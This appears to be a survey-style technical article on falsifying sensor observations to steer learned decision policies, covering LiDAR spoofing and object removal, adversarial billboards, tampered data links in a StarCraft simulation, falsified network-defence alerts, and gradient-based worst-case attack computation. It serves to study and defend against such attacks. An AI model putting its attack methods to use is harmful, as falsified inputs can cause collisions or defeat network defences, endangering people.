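# False sensor inputs against learned decision policies: how they steer actions, how fuzzing reveals the policy, and what defences achieve

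## What a learned policy is and how its observations can be false

A learned decision policy is a trained model that maps a system's observations to its actions. An observation may be a camera image or a distance reading, and an action may be a steering angle, a braking force or a move in a game. Engineers train such policies for tasks whose rules are hard to write by hand. The policy relies on observations for its information about the world, so anyone who can falsify them can change its actions without touching the model, the motors or the brakes.

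### States, observations and returns

The theory of such systems rests on a handful of terms. The state is the true condition of the world at one moment, as far as it matters to the task. The observation is what the policy receives about that state. The action is what the policy puts out, and the reward is a number that scores the result of each step. Added up over an episode (one game, one drive), the rewards make the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

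G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and stochastic if it assigns a probability to each action in a state and samples an action from those probabilities.

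In a plain MDP, the policy receives the state itself. Real sensors give only incomplete information about the state, so a partially observable MDP adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, points out that the plain MDP is the special case in which this function passes the state on unchanged. An attacker who tampers with the sensor changes this function. The transitions and rewards still depend on the true state, but the policy responds to the altered observation.

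### A constructed example: the braking vehicle

The following case is constructed and describes no real vehicle. A vehicle moves at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It reads the distance ten times a second, so it covers 1 m between readings. Its policy has one rule: brake at 5 m/s² once the measured distance is 15 m or less, and otherwise hold speed. From speed v, with deceleration a, a vehicle needs v²/2a to stop, here 100/10 = 10 m. It therefore comes to rest 5 m short of the obstacle. (This assumes that one reading falls at exactly 15 m. Otherwise braking starts up to a metre later and the margin shrinks accordingly.)

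The state here is the true distance and the speed, while the observation is only the measured distance. If the obstacle is 15 m away but the reading is 20 m, the vehicle holds its speed while the obstacle stays still. If the next reading is true, the vehicle starts braking at 14 m and stops 4 m short of the obstacle, 1 m closer than if the first reading had been true. Five false readings in a row use up the margin. Harm typically builds up over several steps in decision policies, which is one reason why results about image classifiers, which give one answer to one picture, are not enough to determine how vulnerable a policy is.

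The one-threshold rule stands in for a trained network, which has thousands or millions of parameters instead of the single number 15. Nobody can find a network's thresholds by reading through its parameters. Both the rule and the network have a boundary between observations that lead to braking and observations that do not, and the attacker tries to move an observation across it. A small error in the reading moves the rule's braking point by the same small amount, but there is no such guarantee for a network, and early experiments on game-playing policies showed that small errors can make a network fail badly.

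### How training produces a policy, and why it then stops

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters, lets the policy act (usually in a simulator), records the rewards, and adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. It repeats this many millions of times. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which can take in raw images. Other methods, such as behavioural cloning, which fits a network to recorded decisions, can also produce learned policies. Both reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning produce a mapping from observations to actions, and both leave the policy vulnerable to false observations.

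Developers then usually freeze the parameters. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the train-then-fix paradigm and trace it from a backgammon program of the 1990s through AlphaGo to controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped vessels used in fusion research. They oppose the practice because the world changes and a fixed policy doesn't adapt. They also present the argument in its favour, which is that testers can examine a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and put bounds on its performance before anyone relies on it. Tests of a policy that takes in images can't be exhaustive, since they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but earlier results still describe the policy because it hasn't changed.

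There are also more mundane reasons not to retrain a policy. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access to the training data, the cost of retraining, and rules that require an approved policy to be validated again after any change. In aviation, the March 2024 machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covered only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and did not yet extend to reinforcement learning. EASA published a proposed new issue of the guidance in June 2026. Its paper for a regulators' conference that September still counted reinforcement learning among emerging technologies (EASA, 2026).

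Some deployed policies keep learning. Behdin and colleagues describe two such systems. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, goes from deployment to newly collected data and back to deployment in 1.5 to 2 hours. A system at the ride-hailing company Lyft updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches between drivers and riders. Fixed policies are still the usual case, and the one considered here. A fixed policy's parameters don't change, but it may still choose its actions at random.

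### What falsification at run time leaves out

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training, through the data or the model itself. Evasion attacks alter the inputs of a trained model, so falsifying a policy's observations at run time is a form of evasion.

If an attacker slips doctored recordings into the training set, the braking vehicle may learn a threshold of 8 m and then crash even when its readings are true. An attacker who corrupts the reward during training, so that it favours speed and ignores collisions, gets a similar result. If an attacker disables the brakes, the policy gives the right command but the vehicle doesn't slow down. In run-time falsification, nobody has tampered with the training, the threshold is sound and the brakes work, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle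 because the policy received a false reading.

The division holds for a fixed policy but is less clean for one that keeps learning, because false observations become part of its later training data. It also matches the focus of the research. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts published attacks by the part of the system they disturb. It finds that relatively few interfere with rewards or actions, and most interfere with the policy's environment, its training data or its observations, which are among the most studied targets.

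Faulty sensors also produce false observations, but an attacker can time a false reading for the one second in which it does harm. A vehicle that copes with random errors of 2 m may therefore fail when an attacker introduces an error of the same size.

### Access to the policy, and fuzzing

How well an attacker can choose false inputs depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the policy's parameters, such as the number 15 in the example. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, or only publicly visible behaviour, and has to find out where the vehicle starts to brake. NIST defines white-box attacks more broadly, as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Between white-box and black-box attacks it places a range of grey-box attacks, in which the attacker might know a network's architecture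 but not its parameters. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

Fuzzing is a common way to test a system with black-box access. It automatically runs the system on many generated or mutated inputs and uses the responses to choose the next ones. Fuzzing a policy can reveal both the observations that lead to dangerous actions and the points where the policy switches from one action to another.

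### The experiments of 2017

By 2013 researchers had shown that small, computed changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it, even when a person saw no difference. It was not obvious that such changes would also work on policies. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, but a policy generates its own as it trains. Two policies for the same game may therefore rely on different features of the screen, so an attack designed for one might not work on the other.

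Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested this on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with three algorithms. DQN estimates the return of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points and kept at most three of the best. Each observation consisted of the last four screen images, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, which gave 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The score for each test was the average return over ten runs.

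To falsify the images they used the fast gradient sign method, a cheap technique from image classification. It starts from a loss J, which measures how far the policy's output lies from putting all its weight on the action it currently rates highest. The gradient of J with respect to the image x gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises that loss. The attack then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in its own direction:

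η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Adding η to the image pushes the policy away from its preferred action, which is usually a good one if the policy is well trained. Calculating η requires the network's parameters, so this form of the attack is white-box.

In many cases, a change of ε = 0.001, a thousandth of the brightness range, cut the return by half or more. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable, though the DQN policies tended to be affected most. Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change on a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, that total can turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white, and for a given ε this version did the most damage. In Pong, one such change drew a false ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point.

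The result for a change of a thousandth is strong evidence about the network and weaker evidence about any attack on a complete system. Huang and colleagues note that the altered image is identical to the original once both are stored in the usual 8-bit format, which has only 256 levels of brightness. This is evidence, as they intend, that no human would notice the change. But it also means that an attacker in front of an 8-bit camera could not make this particular change, because conversion to 8 bits would erase it. The attacker would have to alter the numbers after conversion, just before they enter the network. However, the gradient method is a crude one-step approximation chosen for speed, so better attacks should do more harm at the same ε.

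In the next experiments, the attacker had no access to the target's parameters, so it trained a separate policy for the same game, computed the changes on that policy, and applied them to the target. The attack was less effective this way, and weaker still when the attacker did not know which algorithm had trained the target, but it still lowered the return significantly in most games. When the changes were concentrated on a few pixels, an attack computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm was nearly as effective as one computed on the target itself. The paper calls all of these attacks black-box, which understates what the attacker knew. The attacker could always train on the same game, and in the easier variant also knew the target's architecture and training settings, which NIST would class as grey-box.

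These experiments measured lost points and did not test whether an attacker could choose the policy's actions. Steering a vehicle to a chosen place is more serious than making it drive badly. Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir studied that kind of control at about the same time. According to Ilahi and colleagues, they placed an attacker between the game and a DQN policy, trained a second policy on a reward the attacker chose, and altered the images so that the DQN policy followed the second policy's actions. The altered images succeeded about 70% of the time when transferred from one model to another.

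### The order of an assessment

A team responsible for a deployed policy has an advantage over most attackers because it holds the parameters. A sensible first step is to define a threat model, which specifies which observations an attacker can falsify, by how much, how often, and with what knowledge. For the vehicle, an attacker might be able to falsify the distance reading by up to 3 m at every step. The team can then use its full access to compute the worst false observations within those limits, so that it knows how bad the outcome could be before estimating how likely it is.

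The team then acts as an outside attacker, fuzzing the policy and trying to infer its structure from the responses and from recordings of ordinary operation. For the vehicle, the test is whether a bystander who films a few dozen stops can work out the 15 m figure. If so, keeping the figure secret should not count as a defence.

Next, the team hardens the policy, by further training or by changes at run time, and uses the worst-case computation to measure the improvement. The last step is to protect the sensor channel and check the observations that arrive through it. Training alone cannot enable the vehicle's policy to distinguish a true reading of 20 m from a false one, because 20 m is an ordinary distance. That requires a second source of information or a channel that the attacker cannot write to.

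## Setting out what the attacker can falsify and what the attacker knows

A threat model has to state the attacker's goal as well as the channel, the size and frequency of the false observations, and the attacker's knowledge. The assessor has to settle all of this before computing anything, because a search for the worst false observation covers only the limits the assessor sets. If those limits fit no real attacker, the result won't apply to one.

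### Size, timing and goals

Size has a compact mathematical form. For each true state s, the perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the attacker can present in that state. Researchers often draw this set as a ball around the true observation o(s), with a falsification budget ε as its radius:

B(s) = {o : ‖o − o(s)‖ ≤ ε}

If the obstacle is 15 m from the braking vehicle and ε is 3 m, B(s) holds every reading from 12 m to 18 m. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel, so the attacker may change all the pixels at once, each by up to ε. The set doesn't have to be a ball. An attacker who can overwrite the reading can present any number the sensor can output, while one who hangs up a poster can change a few pixels drastically and the rest not at all.

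The timing of a sensor error matters as much as its size. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. It grades each attack by how precisely the attacker controls the error, whether the error stands out from ordinary faults, and its continuity, meaning whether it affects a single frame (one complete image or scan), several frames or every frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium grade. But tracking software carries objects over from one frame to the next, so it can fill the gaps and make the error continuous. Errors can also fade between the sensor and the brakes, so Zhang and colleagues warn that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system.

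An attacker may want only to lower the return, to trigger a chosen action, to bring the system to a chosen end state, or to cause a safety violation such as a collision. Achieving one of these goals does not always achieve another. If an attacker holds the braking vehicle's reading at 15 m or below for two seconds on an empty road, the vehicle stops unnecessarily, which lowers the return but causes no collision. A policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred can still have a good average return, so an assessor who cares about collisions should count them directly.

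### Signals aimed at a sensor

LiDAR sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. A full scan combines these distance readings into a three-dimensional point cloud. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a sensor chip with built-in defences, explains that a sensor without such defences cannot distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives while the receiver is open. An attacker with a laser can therefore add false points or drown out true ones.

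An attacker who can add false points to a LiDAR scan cannot necessarily make a car detect a false obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues tried to make a car detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 m ahead. Their target was Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system in which a neural network detects objects and separate software plans the manoeuvre. They first measured how many false points an attacker could create in the sensor's output, and found about 100, of which about 60 were stable. Then they added such points to recordings from real roads and ran Apollo's detector on them. Blind spoofing, which used patterns from earlier work such as a false wall, never produced a detected obstacle.

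They next used optimisation to search for the arrangement of points, within the measured limits, that most raised the detector's confidence in an obstacle close ahead. Optimisation alone succeeded 30% of the time on average, because the search kept getting stuck at arrangements that no small change could improve. Combining it with sampling across the whole range of arrangements raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another car waiting at a traffic light indefinitely.

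The whole improvement from zero to 75% came from knowing the model. The attack required white-box access to the detector and to the software that processes its output, which Cao and colleagues thought an attacker could obtain by reverse engineering. They added the false points to recordings and did not test the attack on a moving car.

Removing a real object takes less knowledge than inventing a false one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), attacked a real car from the roadside as it approached a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. The attack drowned out the true echoes and required no knowledge of the detector or of the sensor's timing. With one recent sensor, at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at every distance from 70 m down to 20 m, which is the braking distance at that speed,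 excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the same detector always found the pedestrian between 40 m and 10 m.

Some recent sensors vary the spacing of their pulses so that they can recognise their own echoes, which is called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack for these sensors, which uses some knowledge of when the sensor scans. At 60 km/h it succeeded every time beyond 40 m, but only 50% of the time between 20 m and 30 m. The attack seems to have added nothing at that closer range, because in this set-up the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time there without any attack.

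Injecting a false object was harder on current sensors. The attacker must predict where the sensor will scan next, and randomised timing prevents this. Injection still worked at 60 km/h on an older sensor with a fixed scan pattern.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source system. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h when they removed the car from the point cloud, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Both speeds were low, and nobody in this work has shown the full chain from laser to crash at 60 km/h. The vehicle detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, so no weakness in a learned model caused the collision. It happened because the points were missing, and extra training could not have restored them.

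Vehicles also work out their position by matching each LiDAR scan to a map or to earlier scans. In real-world tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) induced position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) also disrupted localisation in surroundings with many distinctive shapes, where older methods had no effect. The attacker knows the vehicle's route and sensor specifications but has no access to its software or data. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 m could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

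Attackers' ability to falsify sensor data changes from year to year. Cao and colleagues could cover a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, whereas Nagata and colleagues cite later work that replaced nearly every point across 80 degrees. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, allows for thousands of false points per frame. Sensors have also improved. Zhang and colleagues still consider it difficult to place a false object within 5 m of a modern sensor, which is about where Cao and colleagues put theirs. They think a moving false object farther away is more feasible, because the car's prediction software may predict a collision and trigger the brakes. A sensor threat model should therefore state its date and the sensor generation.

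All these attackers work from outside the sensor. They generally have to aim and keep transmitting, and to create false objects they also have to match the timing of the scan. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malware inside the sensor, which an attacker triggers remotely once the sensor is in service. An assessor who lists only roadside attackers will miss this threat, which belongs under suppliers and software updates.

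### Objects placed in the scene

An attacker can also change what is in front of the sensor without tampering with the sensor itself. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (2019), did this to an end-to-end driving policy, a single network that takes in the camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command and outputs steering and speed. Their attacker owns a roadside screen with a camera, which is used to estimate the approaching car's position. The attacker wants the car to follow a chosen path, a more ambitious goal than making it drive badly.

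At each step, the attacker works out the steering angle s* that would keep the car on the chosen path, then computes a picture M for the screen that makes the network put out roughly that angle. The attacker cannot control the light, the weather or the exact viewpoint, so the picture has to work under many variations T of the scene. The computation minimises

L(M) = E_T |N(T(f(C, M))) − s*| + R(M)

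Here C is the camera's view, f pastes the picture where the screen appears in that view, N is the network's steering output, and R(M) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels in the picture. E_T averages over the variations, and Patel and colleagues found that the attack depended on this averaging.

In tests of the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, a sequence of pictures made a car that should have driven straight on move to the wrong side of the road. In heavy rain and traffic, the same sequence made the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. A single still picture was not enough in this scenario. In the other scenario, a single still picture made a car skip a right turn and drive straight towards the billboard, both in ordinary light and at dusk.

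Patel and colleagues show that such control is possible in a simulator, but they give no success rate over many trials, so it is unclear how often it would work. The attacker also needed access to the network. No single ε describes the perturbation set, because pixels outside the screen keep their true values, pixels inside it can take any value the screen can show, and the screen fills more of the image as the car approaches.

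### Compromised data links

An attacker who controls the link between the sensor and the policy can set the policy's input values exactly, without needing a laser or a billboard. The attacker can even make changes so small that a camera's conversion to 8 bits would have erased them.

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, simulated this in a military version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The policy directs one force from a 256 × 256 map image and a list of 287 other values, such as the type, health and position of units. An attacker with white-box access intercepts these observations and alters them with the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used on Atari games. The study tested policies trained with two algorithms, A3C and PPO (which limits how far each update can change the policy),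 in two scenarios, an attack across a dry riverbed and the defence of a base.

In most combinations, the median reward over 100 episodes fell steeply at budgets of only 0.05 and 0.08. At a budget of 0.1 in the riverbed scenario, the force's aircraft, which it needed to win, finished with 2% of their health on average. Troops wandered back and forth or moved to parts of the map with no enemy in them. At small budgets the results varied widely between episodes, so the attacker could not rely on disrupting any particular battle.

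Attacks barely affected the policy trained with A3C for the riverbed scenario, which played poorly even without an attack. To find out why, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped PPO's training early, at about the same level of play, and found similar resistance. Both weak policies gave almost the same output for all inputs near a given observation. A policy that hardly responds to its observations is hard to mislead but also of little use. An assessor should therefore always report the return without an attack next to the return under attack.

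The damage also depended on which link the attacker altered. At smaller budgets, altering only the map image did nearly as much damage as altering everything, while altering only the 287 other values did little. The poorly trained policy was again the exception. An assessor who treats the observations as one channel would overrate the threat from an intruder who can reach only the unit data.

Dabholkar and colleagues kept the budget small so that a person watching the map would notice nothing. That limit is sensible when someone is watching, but on a link that nobody inspects, the attacker has no reason to be subtle. The budget should then be based on whatever automatic check the system performs. The same applies to a language-model agent that receives a false output from one of its tools.

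### False alerts and missed alerts

Some policies receive lists of alerts instead of images. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained policies to defend a simulated network of 100 computers and 172 links. Each policy observes one bit for each computer, showing whether an intruder has compromised it, and one bit for each link. It can isolate and patch a computer, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing.

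The attacker in this study can add at most two false alerts and suppress at most two true ones per step, and only on certain computers. In the widest setting, the attacker can raise false alerts on eight computers and suppress true ones on two. There are 37 ways to pick up to two computers out of eight and 4 ways to pick up to two out of two, so B(s) contains at most 148 observations, including the true one. The gradient method does not help because alerts are bits, which cannot change by small amounts. The attacker instead tries each computer in turn and keeps the changes that most reduce the value or probability of the best action.

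The attacker cannot access the real policy and so estimates that value with a surrogate policy. Han and colleagues trained the surrogate on only the part of the network the attacker could see, either 34 or 51 computers. With 51 visible computers and the widest setting, the intruder took the critical server in almost every run. Without tampering, a well-trained policy kept the server safe and preserved 82 of the 100 computers. The surrogate also worked against a policy trained with a different algorithm, so Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence.

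These success rates do not apply to a fixed policy, because the attacker falsified the alerts during training so that the defender learned a worse policy, which is a poisoning attack. The attacker can still be described in the same way, by a short list of computers and a cap per step. The list favours the attacker, because Han and colleagues filled it with the computers that an unrestricted attack chose most often. A real intruder would have to use whichever computers they could access.

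A larger budget per step does not always make an attack stronger. With six computers available for false alerts, one false and one missing alert per step did more damage than two of each. Han and colleagues explain that the smaller attack was probably spread over more training steps.

### Indirect falsification

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who built the FARLAND framework for training network-defence policies, object to threat models of this kind, such as the one in earlier work by Han and colleagues. A network-defence policy gets its observations from logs and traffic data, which encryption can protect from tampering. An intruder able to rewrite this data at will would be unlikely to start by attacking the policy. They argue that the more realistic danger is an attacker whose actions produce accurate but misleading records.

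On a network, the attacker has already compromised some computers and can make them transfer files, log in to other machines or send messages just as ordinary users do. The logs record all this correctly. The attacker must work out which observation would mislead the policy most, and which actions would most probably produce that observation. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose to find the actions by running a probabilistic model of the network in reverse, from the desired observation to its likely causes.

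Their experiment was simpler than the proposal. On a network of ten computers, an attacker who mixed in user-like actions stole the protected data most of the time, and the defending policy never learned a suitable response. As in Han's study, the deception was present during training, so the experiment reveals little about a policy that is already fixed. The objection is persuasive for networks with well-protected logs but much less so for a sensor, where an outsider can produce a false reading without breaking into anything.

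Indirect falsification also occurs on roads. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's beams, making objects appear or vanish without a false signal. In simulation, this disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to dangerous driving. Patel's billboard attack was also indirect, since the camera recorded the screen accurately. In a game, an opponent can mislead a policy merely by moving strangely, an attack known as an adversarial policy. In all these cases, the sensor works correctly and the data arrives unaltered, so encrypting the link would not help.

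### What the attacker knows

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify the attacker's knowledge of the model with three yes-or-no questions: whether the attacker needs the network's architecture, its parameters, and the ability to query it. The answers suggest a ranking of attacks by how much knowledge they require.

An attacker who knows the policy's full parameters is in the strongest position, because they can compute gradients and test every idea in private. The next strongest attacker knows only the architecture or the training environment, and can use transferred attacks like those of Huang and colleagues.

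An attacker who does not know the policy's parameters can query the policy instead, but this may take many queries. One method nudges each input value up and down and watches how the output changes, which takes two queries per value. That means two queries for the braking vehicle, but 56,448 for a single one of Huang and colleagues' Atari observations, which have 28,224 values each. Xiao and colleagues rate the method as too slow to use while the policy is running, and propose sampling the values that matter most. Attacks also differ in the output they need. In one of Xiao and colleagues' attacks, the attacker trains a surrogate on the policy's scores for every possible action, whereas an outsider would usually see only the chosen action. A threat model that includes "query access" should therefore specify how many queries, on which inputs and with what output.

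An attacker who has only recordings of the policy's behaviour is in the weakest position. This attacker can see what the policy did in the situations that arose but cannot test it in others. The attacker can still fit a surrogate to the recordings and use it to prepare attacks.

The ranking covers only knowledge of the model, but attackers need other knowledge too, and the term "white-box" is used for both. Sato and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker knows the sensor's scan pattern and where it is scanning at that moment, whereas Cao and colleagues use it to mean access to the detector and the software around it. It is safer to record these two kinds of knowledge separately.

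| Study | Knowledge of the model | Other knowledge or access | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Full | Which false points the sensor accepts | Recordings and a simulator |
| Sato and colleagues, removal | None | Scan timing, for sensors with fingerprinting | Real vehicles |
| Nagata and colleagues | None | Route and sensor specifications | Simulation and real-world tests |
| Patel and colleagues | Full | The car's position relative to the screen | Simulator |
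| Dabholkar and colleagues | Full | Control of the data link | Simulator |
| Han and colleagues | None, but a surrogate | Part of the network map; control of some alerts | Emulated network |

In this group, the attacks that worked on real vehicles needed no knowledge of the model, while those that needed full knowledge ran on recordings or in simulators. The sample is small, but it should make an assessor wary of dismissing an attacker who knows nothing about the model.

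It is usually prudent to assume that the attacker knows the design of any defence. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* assumes that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random values that the sensor picks for each pulse. Because the sensor keeps picking new values, its owner doesn't have to redesign it every time a document leaks, which would be impractical.

### How the wrong threat model misleads

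Suppose an assessor of the braking vehicle allows errors of up to 3 m at every step. At worst, the attacker makes an obstacle at 12 m appear to be at 15 m. The vehicle then brakes from 12 m, needs 10 m, and stops 2 m short, so it passes. A different attacker can report any distance, but only for six readings, a little over half a second. If those readings show a clear road from 15 m onwards, the vehicle starts braking at 9 m and hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 9), or about 3.2 m/s. The assessment was correct for errors of up to 3 m, but it should have considered an attacker who can report any distance for a short time.

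Small per-pixel budgets cause the same mistake with images. A billboard can turn a pixel from black to white, a thousand times the change of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues tested. Proof that a policy withstands every change of 0.001 would be useful, but it wouldn't cover the billboard or an attacker who invents objects. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that inserts the same false object into both the camera and LiDAR data, and a detector accepted the object in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). That detector, PointPillars, works from LiDAR points, so the figure doesn't establish that a system comparing the two sensors would have accepted the object too. It does show that a detector can accept a false observation that is far outside a small budget.

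The opposite error is to place no limit on what the attacker can falsify. If B(s) contains every possible image in every state, the attacker can show the same empty road forever, and the images then carry no information about the state. The best guaranteed return comes from a policy that ignores its camera, which for a vehicle with no other sensor probably means staying parked. Every useful policy that relies on the camera fails under this threat model, so the assessor learns nothing about which one to deploy.

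A passer-by has much less power than that. Xiao and colleagues list ten attacks on observations and mark none as physically feasible, because all ten alter the image after the camera has taken it. For a passer-by, B(s) should contain the images the camera would take, from the angles at which the vehicle passes, if someone placed an object or a light within reach of the road. This set is much harder to write down than a single ε. The random shifts, blurs and changes of light in the billboard study are one rough way to describe it.

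## Finding the most damaging false observations when the policy is known

An assessor who knows the policy's parameters and has chosen a perturbation set B(s) can compute how much harm an attacker could do within that set. Because harm builds up over several steps, the assessor has to look for the worst sequence of observations, not just the worst single one.

### The attacker's planning problem

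Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formulated this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which much later work has adopted. It adds an attacker ν to an ordinary MDP. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the policy ν(s), which must lie in B(s), and the policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)). The environment then transitions from s, not from ν(s). For simplicity, the true observation of a state is the state itself, so a false observation ŝ is another state in B(s).

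Suppose the policy is fixed. For each state there is a lowest expected return to which an attacker can push the policy, and Theorem 2 of the paper shows how to compute it. Start with any guess V of these values and apply the following operator again and again:

(ℒV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The bracket holds the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this over the possible next states and the policy's actions, and the attacker picks the ŝ with the lowest average. The false observation ŝ appears only inside π. Each application of the update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so any first guess converges to the values under the strongest attacker.

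An operator of this kind normally contains a maximum over the policy's own actions. Here the policy has no choices left to make, because its parameters are fixed, and from the attacker's side it is just another part of the environment. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of moving from s to s′ after showing ŝ is

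p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

Under mild conditions, an ordinary MDP has an optimal solution that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The strongest attacker therefore needs neither memory nor randomness, and the assessor can search for it with any standard planning or reinforcement learning method. If the policy has a memory of earlier observations, the attacker's state must include that memory. Choosing the best policy against an attacker who adapts to it is harder, and sometimes no policy is best in every state.

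*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, illustrates the calculation with a small grid of cells. The policy earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap, and the attacker may report any cell next to the true one. The policy reaches the target easily without an attacker, but the best attacker repeatedly leads it into a trap. The policy is a table that lists the right action for every cell, so it has no approximation errors to exploit, and a neural network that reproduced the table perfectly would be just as vulnerable.

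### The braking vehicle, worked backwards

The braking vehicle example is small enough to solve by hand. The attacker can add up to 7 m to any reading, and the harm is the speed at impact. We assume that the vehicle keeps braking once it has started. The calculation begins near the obstacle and works outwards.

At 8 m, the highest reading the attacker can present is 15 m, so the vehicle brakes. It needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 m/s. At 9 m, a true reading starts the brakes and gives an impact at 3.2 m/s, whereas a reading of 16 m lets the vehicle roll on to 8 m and hit at 4.5 m/s, so the attacker chooses 16 m. At 10 m, a true reading would let the vehicle stop just as it reaches the obstacle, and a false one again leads to an impact at 4.5 m/s. A false reading remains the attacker's better choice at every metre out to 15 m. Farther out, the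 vehicle holds its speed on a true reading, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify it.

The worst case is therefore an impact at about 4.5 m/s, and it takes only seven false readings, at true distances of 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9 m. The attacker doesn't need to add the full 7 m each time, because any reading above 15 m works. That takes a few centimetres at 15 m but more than 6 m at 9 m.

Harm doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. An added error of up to 5 m is harmless because the vehicle still starts to brake at 10 m or earlier. Above 5 m, a budget of b metres gives an impact speed of √(10b − 50), which is 3.2 m/s for 6 m and 4.5 m/s for 7 m. An assessor who tested errors of 1, 3 and 5 m would see no collision and might wrongly expect none at 7 m.

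### From one gradient step to a trained attacker

A policy that takes in images has too many possible states to list, so practical attacks approximate the calculation. They differ mainly in how many future steps they account for.

Huang and colleagues' fast gradient sign method looks only at the present action. Projected gradient descent also tries to make the policy's preferred action less likely, but it takes several smaller steps, and after each one it moves the observation back inside B(s) if it has strayed out:

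ŝ ← Proj[ŝ + α · sign(∇J(ŝ))]

Here α is the step size, J is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and Proj maps the result back into B(s). The extra steps find a more damaging change within the same budget, but the attacker still aims to spoil a single action.

The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues also looks at one action, but it takes the whole distribution of actions into account. It searches B(s) for the observation that moves this distribution farthest from the one that the true observation produces, and it measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a policy that outputs a mean action μ with a fixed spread Σ, the attack maximises

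(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

This quantity has its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero and gives the search no starting direction. The search therefore has to add random noise to move away from that point. Without the noise, an attack program would appear to run normally but leave the observation unchanged.

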